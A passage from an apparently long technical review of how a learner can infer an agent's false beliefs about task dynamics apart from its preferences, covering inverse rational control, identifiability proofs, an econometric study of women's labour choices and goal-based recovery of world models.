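| Very many | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The animal is too hopeful soon after a press and too doubtful after a long wait. A learner that inferred only the animal's state estimates would find errors in both directions, but a single pair of wrong rates explains them all. In Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenes, the trucks did not move, so the student's belief about what was behind the building did not depend on such rates.

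### Inverse rational control

Wu and colleagues call an agent rational if it does what is best according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. Inverse rational control looks for the model and rewards that would make the observed behaviour rational in this sense. It assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task, for example that food comes and goes at some fixed rate, but may have the numbers wrong. The unknown parameters, together called θ, are the rates and colour reliability that the agent assumes, and its costs and rewards.

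The learner in this first version sees the colours as well as the actions, so only the agent's state estimates are hidden. Wu and colleagues assume here that the agent's uncertainty comes mainly from the ambiguous cue, with little noise added by its own senses. To keep the calculation manageable, they divide each estimate into a limited number of levels and let it drift a little between neighbouring levels. The learner can therefore work out only how probable each level was at each moment.

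It does so with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which repeats two steps. Starting from a guess at θ, the learner calculates the probability of each possible state estimate at every time step, given the recorded colours and actions. It then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions, and the changes in the estimates, more probable on average. Each round improves the fit to the data, but the algorithm can stop at a θ that is better only than nearby values.

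For the test, Wu and colleagues gave the simulated animal wrong values for all six parameters of the environment. It had the wrong rates for both boxes and believed the colours were slightly more informative than they were. The animal gained 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and lost 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each of the two moves between boxes. From 5,000 time steps, the algorithm recovered values close to the true ones, and its reconstruction of the animal's state estimates correlated strongly with the real estimates. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the limited data.

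Wu and colleagues also simulated a second animal with the recovered parameters, and it pressed, travelled and rested about as often as the original. This check is weaker because different parameters can produce similar behaviour. They note that a larger penalty for pressing can offset a belief that food appears quickly.

### Solving the planning problem for every belief in advance

Dividing state estimates into levels requires a lot of computation in larger tasks, and it doesn't suit an agent that can steer in any direction at any speed. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore do the planning before they look at any behaviour, by training one neural network to act well under every θ in a chosen range. Inverse soft Q-learning also avoids repeated planning, but it does so by penalising inconsistent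 values.

The network receives θ as an input along with the state estimate. Each training episode uses a new θ, and the simulated environment works as that θ specifies. The network thus learns how an agent would act if it believed θ, so one network can represent agents with many different beliefs. The learner then keeps the network fixed and adjusts θ by gradient ascent to maximize the likelihood of the partner's recorded actions.

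The test task comes from neuroscience. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual environment, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the target was. The ground's texture shows how fast the agent is moving but provides no landmarks, so the agent must keep track of its own position. Its state estimate is its most likely position and the uncertainty around it.

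In a simplified version with one dimension, the agent receives no observations. At each step, it adds g × a to its estimated position, where a is its action and g is the distance it thinks a unit of action carries it. It also increases the variance of the estimate by a fixed amount. A wrong g therefore leads to a wrong position estimate. Daptardar and colleagues inferred the agent's parameters, and the true values fell within the 95 per cent error bars in almost all cases. In the two-dimensional version, they recovered separate values of g for moving forward and turning, along with the amount of noise the agent assumed.

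The two-dimensional agent does receive observations, and the learner can't see them. Any action might be the result of many different things the partner may have seen. Even if an observation could take only two values, a trip of 15 steps would allow 32,768 sequences of them. Daptardar and colleagues fill the gap with the single most probable observation at each step. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same title, instead sample 50 possible sequences and choose the θ that maximises the average of

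Σ [log O(o | s; θ) + log π(a | b; θ)]

The sum runs over the time steps of a sequence. The first term measures how plausible the sampled observations are in the states that occurred, and the second measures how well they explain the partner's actions. Kwon and colleagues used 500 trips of five to 15 steps, which they consider a realistic amount of data because subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. The recovered parameters closely matched those of the simulated agent.

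These tests were favourable because an exact match was always available. Daptardar and colleagues generated the behaviour from the same trained policies that the learner later searched. They warn that with real data, finding the best fit in this family of policies does not show that the partner belongs to it.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combines inverse rational control with the study of neural activity. In a test Pitkow describes, the researchers trained an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferred its state estimates from its behaviour, and then identified the activity inside the network that implemented them. This activity provides a check on the inferred estimates that behaviour alone cannot, but few partners can be examined this way.

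### Delayed feedback in a brain-machine interface

The animal in Golub and colleagues' study faced a different source of uncertainty. It could see the cursor it was controlling, but visual feedback takes time to reach the brain, so the position it saw was out of date. If the feedback was three steps old, the animal had to start from the last position it had seen and add the effects it expected from its three latest commands. Its estimate of the current position therefore depended on its model of the interface. Golub and colleagues used expectation-maximisation and their knowledge of the targets to jointly estimate this model, the positions the animal predicted and the length of the delay.

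The method requires access to the neural commands. An interface converts the activity of many neurons into the movement of a cursor, so many patterns of activity produce the same movement. A pattern that would be right according to the animal's model can send the real cursor the wrong way. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, a later study of a brain-machine interface, reports this kind of error. It also explains that recordings of the cursor alone would have missed the error, because from the cursor's velocity the method could infer only a stretched and rotated copy of the actual movement as the subject's intention. A learner who watches a person use a joystick has no comparable access to the neural commands that move the hand.

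### People steering on changing dynamics

*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people's errors in a firefly task came from a wrong model of the controls. Participants used a joystick to steer a virtual vehicle to a remembered target. The researchers changed the joystick's time constant from trial to trial. When it was short, about 0.6 seconds, the joystick mainly set the speed, as in a car on a dry road. When it was long, about 3 seconds, the joystick mainly set the acceleration and steering felt sluggish, as on ice. Participants sensed their motion from a moving platform in darkness, from the visual scene, or from both, and nobody told them how close they had come to the target.

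On average, participants stopped short of the target. In darkness, with only the platform's motion to guide them, they covered 76 per cent of the distance, compared with 88 per cent when they had only the visual scene. People who grow less sure of their position as they travel would tend to stop early, so uncertainty about the state may explain this difference. Participants also went further when the time constant was longer, with a correlation of 0.52 in darkness and 0.36 with vision alone. Uncertainty about the state cannot fully explain this second pattern, because the researchers had adjusted the maximum speed to keep average travel times similar, and the quality of the cues did not change with the time constant.

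Stavropoulos and colleagues explain the pattern by a mistaken estimate of the time constant. In their model, a participant combines a fixed expectation about the time constant with the evidence on each trial. The weight on the evidence is

λ² / (1 + λ²)

where λ is the spread of the expectation divided by the spread of the evidence. The average λ was 0.30 in darkness and 1.02 with vision alone, which correspond to weights of about 0.08 and 0.51. In darkness, in other words, participants barely adjusted to the controls they actually had.

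To check the explanation, the researchers calculated where each participant's actual joystick movements would have led if the estimated time constant had been correct. These believed stopping points no longer depended on the true time constant. The model's parameters were chosen to keep these points close together, which accounts for part of this result. But a model in which participants assumed the same time constant on every trial failed when participants could see the scene, and did about as well as the full model only in darkness. Carrying over the estimate from the previous trial with vision did not explain the errors in darkness.

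### Separating poor sight, effort and believed motion

In tracking tasks, a person follows a moving target with a cursor, and a slow response can have several causes. If the target takes random steps and the person sees its position with some error, the best estimator is the Kalman filter, which moves the estimated position part of the way towards each new observation. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the believed step size to the visual error. With believed steps of 3 units and a visual error of 2, the person moves the estimate 75 per cent of the way. The fraction falls to 52 per cent if the visual error is 4, or if the error stays at 2 but the person believes that the steps are only 1.5 units.

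These two people would follow the target equally slowly on average, but the one with poorer sight would jitter twice as much because their visual errors are twice as large. Unsteady hands also cause jitter, and a reluctance to make large movements also causes delay, so the learner has to estimate all of these together.

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, do this with four models, each more general than the one before. In the simplest, the Kalman filter, visual error is the only unknown. The second adds variability in movement, the third adds a cost of effort, and the fourth, the subjective actor, also allows false beliefs about how the target moves. All the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, so the learner can average over the person's unseen observations exactly, without sampling.

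On simulated data, two minutes of tracking were enough to estimate the visual error at between 0.8 and 1.3 times its true value, on average. When the simulated person had an effort penalty, the two models without one overestimated the visual error, because nothing else in them could account for the delay.

Straub and Rothkopf then reanalysed recordings of three people who had tracked blurred blobs with a computer mouse. The subjective actor predicted the data best for all three. For two of them, the fit implied a belief that the target's velocity carried over from one moment to the next, although the real target had no such velocity. The same people had also judged the blobs' positions in a conventional test with two brief presentations per trial, which provided an independent measure of visual error. At the five higher levels of contrast, the subjective actor's estimates of visual error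 were on average 2.39 times this measure, compared with 3.46 times for the Kalman filter. The original paper gave 1.20 and 1.73 because of a coding mistake, which Straub and Rothkopf reported in their *Correction* (2024). The subjective actor is still closer to the independent measure, but the remaining gap suggests that the model leaves something out. At the lowest contrast, the factor was 4.40, and Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have stopped trying to follow a blob they could still see.

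The conventional test checks only the visual error. The experiment did not independently measure what people believed about the target's motion, so the only evidence for those beliefs is the subjective actor's better fit. This model also fit best in most of the other data tested. It was best for two of three people who followed a target with a finger, while a model with correct beliefs was best for the third. It was also best for recordings of one person, two macaques and a marmoset following a visual pattern with their eyes. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, describes the method as a way to measure movement variability, effort costs and beliefs about the target's motion from a few minutes of tracking.

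### Foraging monkeys

*Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (Alefantis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took the foraging task, previously simulated, and ran it with three macaques that walked freely among three boxes. Food became available fastest at one box and slowest at another, and a coloured pattern of varying reliability indicated how likely a press was to succeed. The monkeys pressed more often at the faster boxes. For one of them, the correlation between a box's speed and its share of presses rose from 0.20 with an unreliable pattern to 0.72 with a reliable one. Alefantis and colleagues did not infer the monkeys' beliefs about the task's dynamics, and they leave fitting a partially observable decision process to future work.

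Their second version of the task shows why such a fit would be useful. In the first version, food was equally likely to arrive at any moment, so the monkey could not use the time since its last press to predict whether food was about to arrive. In the second, which one monkey performed, waiting times clustered around an average, and pressing too early restarted the wait. The median time between presses at the fastest box was 10.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds in the first version. The monkey may have learned the new timing rule, or it may have just read how much of the wait had passed from the screen, because the researchers had also changed the coloured pattern to show this.

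## Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

The learner in the bridge example knew that the traveller loses 4 points by taking the road. Suppose it doesn't know this. A traveller who believes the slip probability is 0.1 and loses nothing by taking the road values the road at 10 and the bridge at 8. A traveller who believes the probability is 0.5 and loses 4 points by taking the road values the road at 6 and the bridge at 4. Both value the road 2 points above the bridge, so both take it with probability 0.88, and the learner can't tell them apart however many such trips it watches.

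We can tell the two travellers apart by lowering the prize. Suppose reaching the destination is worth only 2 points, and they still have to go. The first traveller now values the road at 2 and the bridge at 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and so takes the road with probability 0.77. The second values the road at −2 and the bridge at 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, and so takes the road with probability 0.12.

The smaller prize works because a slip costs the traveller the prize, so the fear of slipping matters less when there is less to lose. The cost of the road stays the same. For a prize W, a believed slip probability p and a road cost c, the road is worth

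W × p + 1 − c

more than the bridge. Trips for one prize give the learner one number, which many pairs of p and c can produce. Trips for two prizes give it a straight line, whose slope is the belief and whose height reveals the cost. The formula also shows how a wrong assumption about the belief distorts the inferred preference. With a prize of 10, underestimating p by 0.1 makes the road seem 1 point cheaper than the traveller finds it. A learner who wrongly assumes that the second traveller believes 0.1 will infer that the road costs this traveller nothing.

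This test requires the learner to know the choice precision. At every prize, a traveller with a precision of 5 who believes 0.1 and pays 1.6 for the road behaves exactly like the second traveller, whose precision is 1. The differences in value are a fifth as large, but the precision is five times as high, so trying more prizes would not tell the two travellers apart.

### Any belief can fit one policy

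An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, trace the general problem to the economist Charles Manski. Writing in 1993 about how young people judge the returns to schooling, Manski pointed out that many combinations of expectations and preferences can fit the same observed choices. For example, a student who leaves school early may dislike studying, or may underestimate how much more she would earn with a diploma.

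Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that the believed dynamics equal the real ones, so only the reward remains to be inferred. Manski noted that this might hold because each generation can learn from the one before. He said it would fail if, for instance, conditions change between generations or the young see only part of what happened to their elders. Surveys show that people do hold false beliefs of this kind. An and colleagues cite Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, who compared people's beliefs about their own survival with actuarial tables, found that they differed substantially, and attributed a 30 per cent shortfall in saving by the young to the difference. The most common alternative to assuming rational expectations is to ask people what they expect, but few data sets contain the answers, and nobody can question the people in old records.

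Even rational expectations do not make the reward identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Rust published negative results for problems without a final period in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 exactly how much remains undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a compact version for soft-optimal choice. Suppose the learner knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the choice precision β. It can then pick any number v(s) for each state and compute

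R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

A partner with this reward would follow exactly the observed policy, and v would be its value function. The learner can therefore choose one number freely for each state. In the 49-cell grid with four actions, the reward consists of 196 numbers. The policy contains only 147 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the reward still has 49 degrees of freedom.

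Cao and colleagues' proof works for any dynamics, so the learner can replace T with any belief B and still find a reward that makes the observed policy soft-optimal. Watching one policy in one environment therefore rules out no beliefs unless the learner knows something about the reward. For example, if v(s) = 0 everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, divided by β. The partner then likes pressing the buttons it presses most, whatever it believes they do. The reward alone explains the partner's behavior, just as the belief alone does in the degenerate solution where the partner believes that every action leads to the target.

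### Irrationality and the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows even less, one that doesn't know whether the partner plans well, badly or perversely. A planner, in their terms, is whatever turns a reward into a policy, so it covers false beliefs along with every other bias and error. The learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly and looks for a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) equals the policy.

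Such a pair exists for any reward, because the planner can be a rule that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is, so observing the policy rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues about a learner that acts on the partner's behalf. Whatever the learner does, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward. In a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2. A learner that tosses a coin can still lose 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss.

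Results like this usually lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why this one does not. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward does so. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this limit, because a few extra lines of code turn the policy into each of them:

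- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the partner does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Even if the learner has found the true pair of planner and reward, it could reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The policy would be the same and the program only slightly longer, so a learner that relies on simplicity cannot tell what the partner wants from what it wants to avoid.

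A version of this reversal remains even when the learner assumes that the partner plans sensibly and that only its beliefs can be wrong. A partner that always steers left may want what is on the left, or it may want what is on the right and believe that the controls are reversed. The learner can tell which by observing the partner on tasks with known rewards, like those Reddy and colleagues used.

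The argument also needs the true pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of human irrationality must specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, they gave different answers about the rational choice in the same problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable account of a person contains information that the person's policy does not.

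This may be wrong, because if the shortest program for the policy works by running a planner on a reward, the true pair could be about as short as the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity would then leave the learner undecided, including about the sign of the reward, instead of misleading it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no accepted definition.

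Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring a partner's preferences requires assumptions about the partner that cannot come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. People must share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, will suffice to infer preferences. They see many options between assuming only simplicity and assuming that people choose rationally apart from random noise.

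The learners in the earlier sections already make the strong assumption that the partner plans competently given its beliefs. This rules out a planner that ignores the reward or pursues its opposite, but not the pair in which the partner likes whatever it does, which here takes the form of the reward with v(s) = 0. To rule out that pair, the learner must also restrict the reward. In the bridge example, the learner assumed that the cost of the road did not change with the prize. Without that assumption, the same trips could be made by a traveller who simply liked the road on days with a large prize and the bridge on days with a small one.

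### Choices that change as the end approaches

An and colleagues show that a partner who plans can reveal both its beliefs and its reward, provided that the reward is fixed and the beliefs do not change through learning. They assume that the learner knows the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden variation in the partner's tastes. With the usual distribution, the partner's choices are soft-optimal with a known precision.

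Their first result applies to problems with a final period, such as a working life that ends in retirement. In such problems, the partner's choice probabilities change over time even though its beliefs and reward do not, because it has fewer and fewer future periods to consider. In the final period it has none, so its choices depend only on immediate reward.

For example, a worker's household has either a low or a high income, and each year she works or stays at home. The learner sets the reward for staying at home to zero. In her last year, she works with probability 0.5 if income is low and 0.8 if it is high, so the reward for working is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 at low income and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at high income. The value of each state at the start of that year is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the two rewards, which is log 2 = 0.69 for low income and log 5 = 1.61 for high income,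 so high income is worth 0.92 more.

One year earlier, with a low income, she works with probability 0.6, so the log-odds of working are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Working has no immediate reward for her at low income, so all 0.41 must come from its expected effect on next year's income. With a discount factor of 0.95, she must believe that working raises her chance of a high income by 0.41 / (0.95 × 0.92), or about 47 percentage points. If the learner also knows that she expects a 20 per cent chance when she stays at home, it can infer that she expects 67 per cent when she works.

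The method can do without the final period. For an action i and a reference action k, soft-optimal choice gives

log [πₜ(i | s) / πₜ(k | s)] = R(s, i) − R(s, k) + γ Σ [B(s′ | s, i) − B(s′ | s, k)] Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The learner subtracts the same equation for the previous period. The rewards cancel because they are the same in both periods, which leaves

Δ log [πₜ(i | s) / πₜ(k | s)] = γ Σ [B(s′ | s, i) − B(s′ | s, k)] ΔVₜ₊₁(s′)

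where Δ stands for the change since the period before. The learner observes the left-hand side. On the right, it knows neither the beliefs nor the changes in value, so it needs a second equation:

ΔVₜ(s) = γ Σ B(s′ | s, k) ΔVₜ₊₁(s′) − Δ log πₜ(k | s)

This follows from the definition of the value function, and the reward again cancels. The learner solves the first equation for the changes in value and substitutes them into the second. This leaves only the beliefs and the observed choice probabilities, and each further period adds equations without adding unknowns. With J states, 2J consecutive periods are enough.

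The substitution works only if the partner believes that the two actions have different enough effects in different states. Choices must also vary enough over time, which the learner can check in the data. Even then, the equations determine only differences between beliefs. In the example, the learner could infer the difference of 47 percentage points but not the belief of 67 per cent. An and colleagues therefore require the learner to know in advance what the partner believes about one action in one state. If the learner knows the partner's beliefs about one action in every state, J + 1 periods are enough.

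Once the learner has inferred the partner's beliefs, it can work out the reward, provided it sets the reward for one action to zero in every state. This assumption is standard in economics, but An and colleagues note that it can bias predictions about what people would do under a new policy.

The cancellation is also the weak point of the method, because it assumes that the reward stays constant. If the worker's knees begin to hurt and she likes working less each year, her choices will change for a reason unrelated to the approaching end. The learner will then attribute the change to beliefs she does not hold.

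### When choices do not change

In a problem without a final period, the partner faces the same future every time it returns to a state, so its choice probabilities in that state stay constant and subtracting them across periods gives no information. An and colleagues instead use a second state variable, w. For the worker, w might be a feature of the wider economy, which people may understand better than their own prospects. The method requires that the partner have correct beliefs about how w changes, and that w change independently of the state variable the partner may be wrong about.

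The reward must be linear in w. The learner compares the partner's choices at three neighbouring values of w and checks whether the log-odds are linear too. Immediate reward adds no curvature, so any curvature must come from the future the partner expects. The learner uses this curvature to infer the partner's beliefs about the other state variable, which requires w to take at least two more values than that variable. The learner must also know all the partner's beliefs about one action and again set that action's reward to zero.

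The learner varies something whose role it knows and watches how the partner's choices respond, as it did when it changed the prize in the bridge example. But this method relies heavily on the assumption that the reward is linear in w. If it isn't, the learner will mistake the curve in the reward for an effect of the partner's beliefs.

An and colleagues extend both results to groups of people with different beliefs or preferences. They assume that the number of types is known and that people of the same type are alike. The learner first works out how each type chooses from how each person's choices are related over time, then analyzes each type separately. This usually requires more periods of data.

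### Women's decisions to work

An and colleagues tested the method with a final period on simulated people, using three states, two actions and six periods of data. When the people had false beliefs and the learner assumed rational expectations, its estimates of the three rewards were off by 27, 40 and 22 per cent. These errors did not shrink as the number of people rose from 300 to 2,500. A learner that also estimated beliefs recovered the rewards accurately, but its estimates of the beliefs were much less precise. When it was given only one row of beliefs in advance, some of the believed probabilities had standard errors above 0.3 even with 2,500 people, making those estimates hardly better than guesses.

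An and colleagues then applied the method to an American survey that followed the same families for decades. The data covered 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, who chose whether to work in a given year. They divided annual household income into low (up to $17,000), medium (up to $150,000) and high. They assumed that all households shared the same beliefs, and that households with a high income and a working wife had correct ones.

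The estimates for households in which the wife was not working were far from the observed changes in income:

| Income now | Believed chance of low, medium, high income next year | Observed chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.4%, 35.5%, 25.2% | 74.7%, 25.0%, 0.2% |
| Medium | 24.3%, 55.6%, 20.1% | 6.9%, 92.1%, 1.1% |
| High | 45.0%, 30.5%, 24.5% | 0.7%, 23.7%, 75.6% |

These figures follow the table of estimates in the 2018 working paper, though the paper's discussion attributes some of them to other groups. An and colleagues interpret them as showing that poor households are too optimistic and rich ones too pessimistic. An, Hu and Xiao also conclude in the journal version, *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (2021), that workers do not hold rational expectations about income.

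Some of these beliefs are hard to believe if taken literally. Households earning more than $150,000 would have to think it 45 per cent likely that they will earn less than $17,000 next year if the wife stays at home. They would also have to be exactly right about what happens if she works. Nobody asked these women what they expected, so there is no independent check. The model also leaves out the husband's decisions about work and any change in how much a woman likes working as she gets older. Any effect these have on her choices has to appear in the fit as beliefs or as a constant reward.

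An and colleagues also calculated how the women would behave if their beliefs were correct. At 55, the probability of working would rise from 45.9 to 47.5 per cent for women with low household incomes and from 63.0 to 64.6 per cent for those with medium incomes, but fall from 65.0 to 61.2 per cent for those with high incomes. Very large errors in belief thus change the probability of working by less than four percentage points. Because the learner has to infer the large errors from these small changes, a slight fault elsewhere in the model could greatly alter the estimated beliefs.

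### Two partners who want the same thing

Cao and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which the learner knows the dynamics its partners use to plan and tries to infer their reward. A person who buys coffee every morning may enjoy the taste or may want to be alert an hour later. Her purchases alone aren't enough to tell which, because the value of an action combines immediate reward and expected future value. If a second person with the same preferences buys coffee just as often in a place where she knows it is decaffeinated, the taste must be the reason.

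In general, the learner writes the earlier formula for R(s, a) once for each partner. The rewards are the same, so the two right-hand sides must be equal, leaving only the two value functions unknown. On the 49-cell grid, this gives 196 linear equations for 98 unknown values. If the two sets of dynamics differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which never affects the policy. Two different discount factors in a single environment can also determine the reward up to a constant.

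Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that the learner can use to check whether the two partners' dynamics differ enough. The test arranges the dynamics in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The rank must be one less than the number of unknown values, so on the grid it must be 97. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can easily change the rank. Cao and colleagues similarly note that if the two environments are almost alike, the equations may have a unique solution, but small errors in the data can change it greatly.

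These equations use the dynamics each partner plans with, so they hold even when those dynamics are false, as long as the learner knows what they are. The learner could therefore use two partners in the same environment who have different known misconceptions. But if the second coffee drinker doesn't know that her coffee is decaffeinated, a learner that uses the real dynamics will wrongly conclude that she buys it for the taste. The learner can sometimes detect such a mistake from the data, because the grid gives twice as many equations as unknowns, and there may be no reward that fits both partners if the learner has the wrong dynamics.

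One partner can be enough if there is a final period. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can then recover a time-invariant reward, again up to a constant, from how the policy changes over time. The learner must know the dynamics and the value of each final state. The partner must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square fails this condition. Adding a bonus to every black square and subtracting a suitably larger one from every white square leaves the partner's behaviour unchanged, because it has to alternate between the colours.

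A learner cannot infer some rewards, however many partners it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather. People may love sunny days, but nothing they do makes the sun shine, so the preference never affects their choices. An and colleagues' second state variable may also change on its own, yet they recover the full reward because they set the reward for one action to zero in every state. This assumption rules out preferences like the love of sunny days.

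### Acting before the question is settled

A learner that cannot tell a false belief from an unusual preference may still have to act. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose considering all the rewards that fit and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest, rather than picking one and treating it as the true reward, as is usual. The learner can also use that loss to judge whether it knows enough for the purpose.

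In the bridge example, the learner might have to choose a route for the traveller, knowing that the real slip probability is 0.1. From trips for the prize of 10, it has learned only that c = 10p − 1, so the road's cost to the traveller could be anywhere from 0 to 9 points, assuming it can't be negative. At the real slip probability, the bridge is worth 8. Choosing the bridge loses 2 points if the road is costless, while choosing the road loses 7 if the road costs 9. A learner that must pick one route should therefore pick the bridge. It can do a little better by choosing at random, taking the road with probability 2/9, which keeps the expected loss to at most 1.56 points. If it had seen a few trips for the smaller prize, it could have avoided nearly all of this loss.

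The table lists what the learner must know in each case. Every row after the first assumes that the partner chooses soft-optimally and that the learner knows the choice precision and, where the future matters, the discount factor.

| What else the learner knows | What it observes | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the partner plans | The complete policy | Neither reward nor beliefs (Armstrong and Mindermann) |
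| The believed dynamics | One policy in one environment without a final period | The reward, except for one free number per state (Cao and colleagues) |
| The believed dynamics of two partners with the same reward, if they differ enough | Both policies | The reward, up to a constant (Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues) |
| The rewards on several tasks | The policy on each task | The believed dynamics, if the tasks rule out the alternatives (Reddy and colleagues) |
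| The prizes, the cost of the bridge, and that the cost of the road is fixed | Choices for two different prizes | The believed slip probability and the cost of the road |
| One belief about one action in one state; one action's reward | Choices that change as a final period approaches | The believed dynamics and the reward (An and colleagues) |
| All beliefs about one action; that action's reward; how a second state variable changes | Constant choices at many values of that variable | The believed dynamics and the reward, if the reward is linear in that variable (An and colleagues) |

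## Recovering a partner's model by choosing its goals

In the bridge example, offering a second prize let the learner separate a fear of slipping from a dislike of the road. A learner that can choose the partner's goals can learn more. Richens and colleagues show how to recover an agent's transition probabilities one at a time by giving it carefully chosen goals. The learner doesn't need to know how the agent works or assume soft-optimal choice. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted a model of the partner to trips whose targets the learner had not chosen.

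### A bet on ten crossings

Suppose the learner tells the traveller to raise one hand and then cross the bridge ten times, returning to the start after each attempt. Raising the left hand means the traveller succeeds if it slips at most k times, and raising the right means it succeeds if it slips more than k times. The crossings are the same either way, so the traveller's choice of hand depends on which outcome it thinks is more likely.

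The table gives the probability of at most k slips in ten crossings, according to two travellers with different beliefs.

| k | Believes each crossing fails with probability 0.1 | Believes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.62 |

A traveller who believes 0.1 raises its right hand when k is 0 and its left hand from k = 1 onwards. A traveller who believes 0.5 switches at k = 5. Dividing the switch point by the number of crossings recovers their beliefs, 0.1 and 0.5. Ten crossings allow only a coarse estimate, since a traveller who believes 0.14 would also switch at k = 1.

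The learner only needs to see which hand goes up. It can find the switch point by repeatedly halving the range of k, so four questions are enough for ten crossings and seven for a hundred. To recover all the dynamics, it repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

In the last section, a traveller who put the chance of slipping at 0.1 and found the road free behaved exactly like one who put it at 0.5 and lost 4 points on the road. Their choices between the bets distinguish them immediately. A dislike of crossing or slipping counts equally against both bets, so it cancels out, provided the traveller would complete all ten crossings whichever bet they chose. But the traveller has to care about winning. Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue only the goal they are given, whereas a person may avoid betting on falling because they think it unlucky.

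### Competence and the error bound

Richens and colleagues use these bets to recover the real dynamics, which requires assumptions about both the environment and the agent. They assume the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its probabilities do not change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A bridge where falling is fatal would break this last condition, because a traveller who fell could not return to cross again.

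The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With a failure rate δ of 0.1, it must succeed at least 36 per cent of the time on a goal that the best agent achieves 40 per cent of the time. Depth is the number of steps that have to happen in order. Ten crossings have a depth of 21, because there is one step for the opening signal and two for each crossing, which are getting onto the bridge and the outcome.

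A higher failure rate makes the switch point less certain. Suppose the real slip probability is 0.5 and the agent knows it. At k = 4, the two bets win with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 cannot take the worse bet, because 0.38 is only 61 per cent of 0.62. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can take it, so it may switch anywhere from 4 to 6, and the learner's estimate may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

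If P is the real probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate differs from it by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Some values of this bound are:

| Real probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Crossings | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 225 | 0.105 |
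| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |

Quadrupling the number of crossings halves the error. We can recover a good model even from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, if it maintains that relative success rate on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula gives, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The last row is less encouraging, because the possible error is twice the slip probability. An agent that knows the slip probability is 0.01 expects to complete 25 crossings without a slip 78 per cent of the time. It will therefore bet on no slips, just as it would if slipping were impossible. The learner needs at least 69 crossings before these two beliefs lead to different choices. Beliefs about rare accidents, which may matter most for safety, are thus among those that take the most crossings to recover.

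### Agents that look one step ahead

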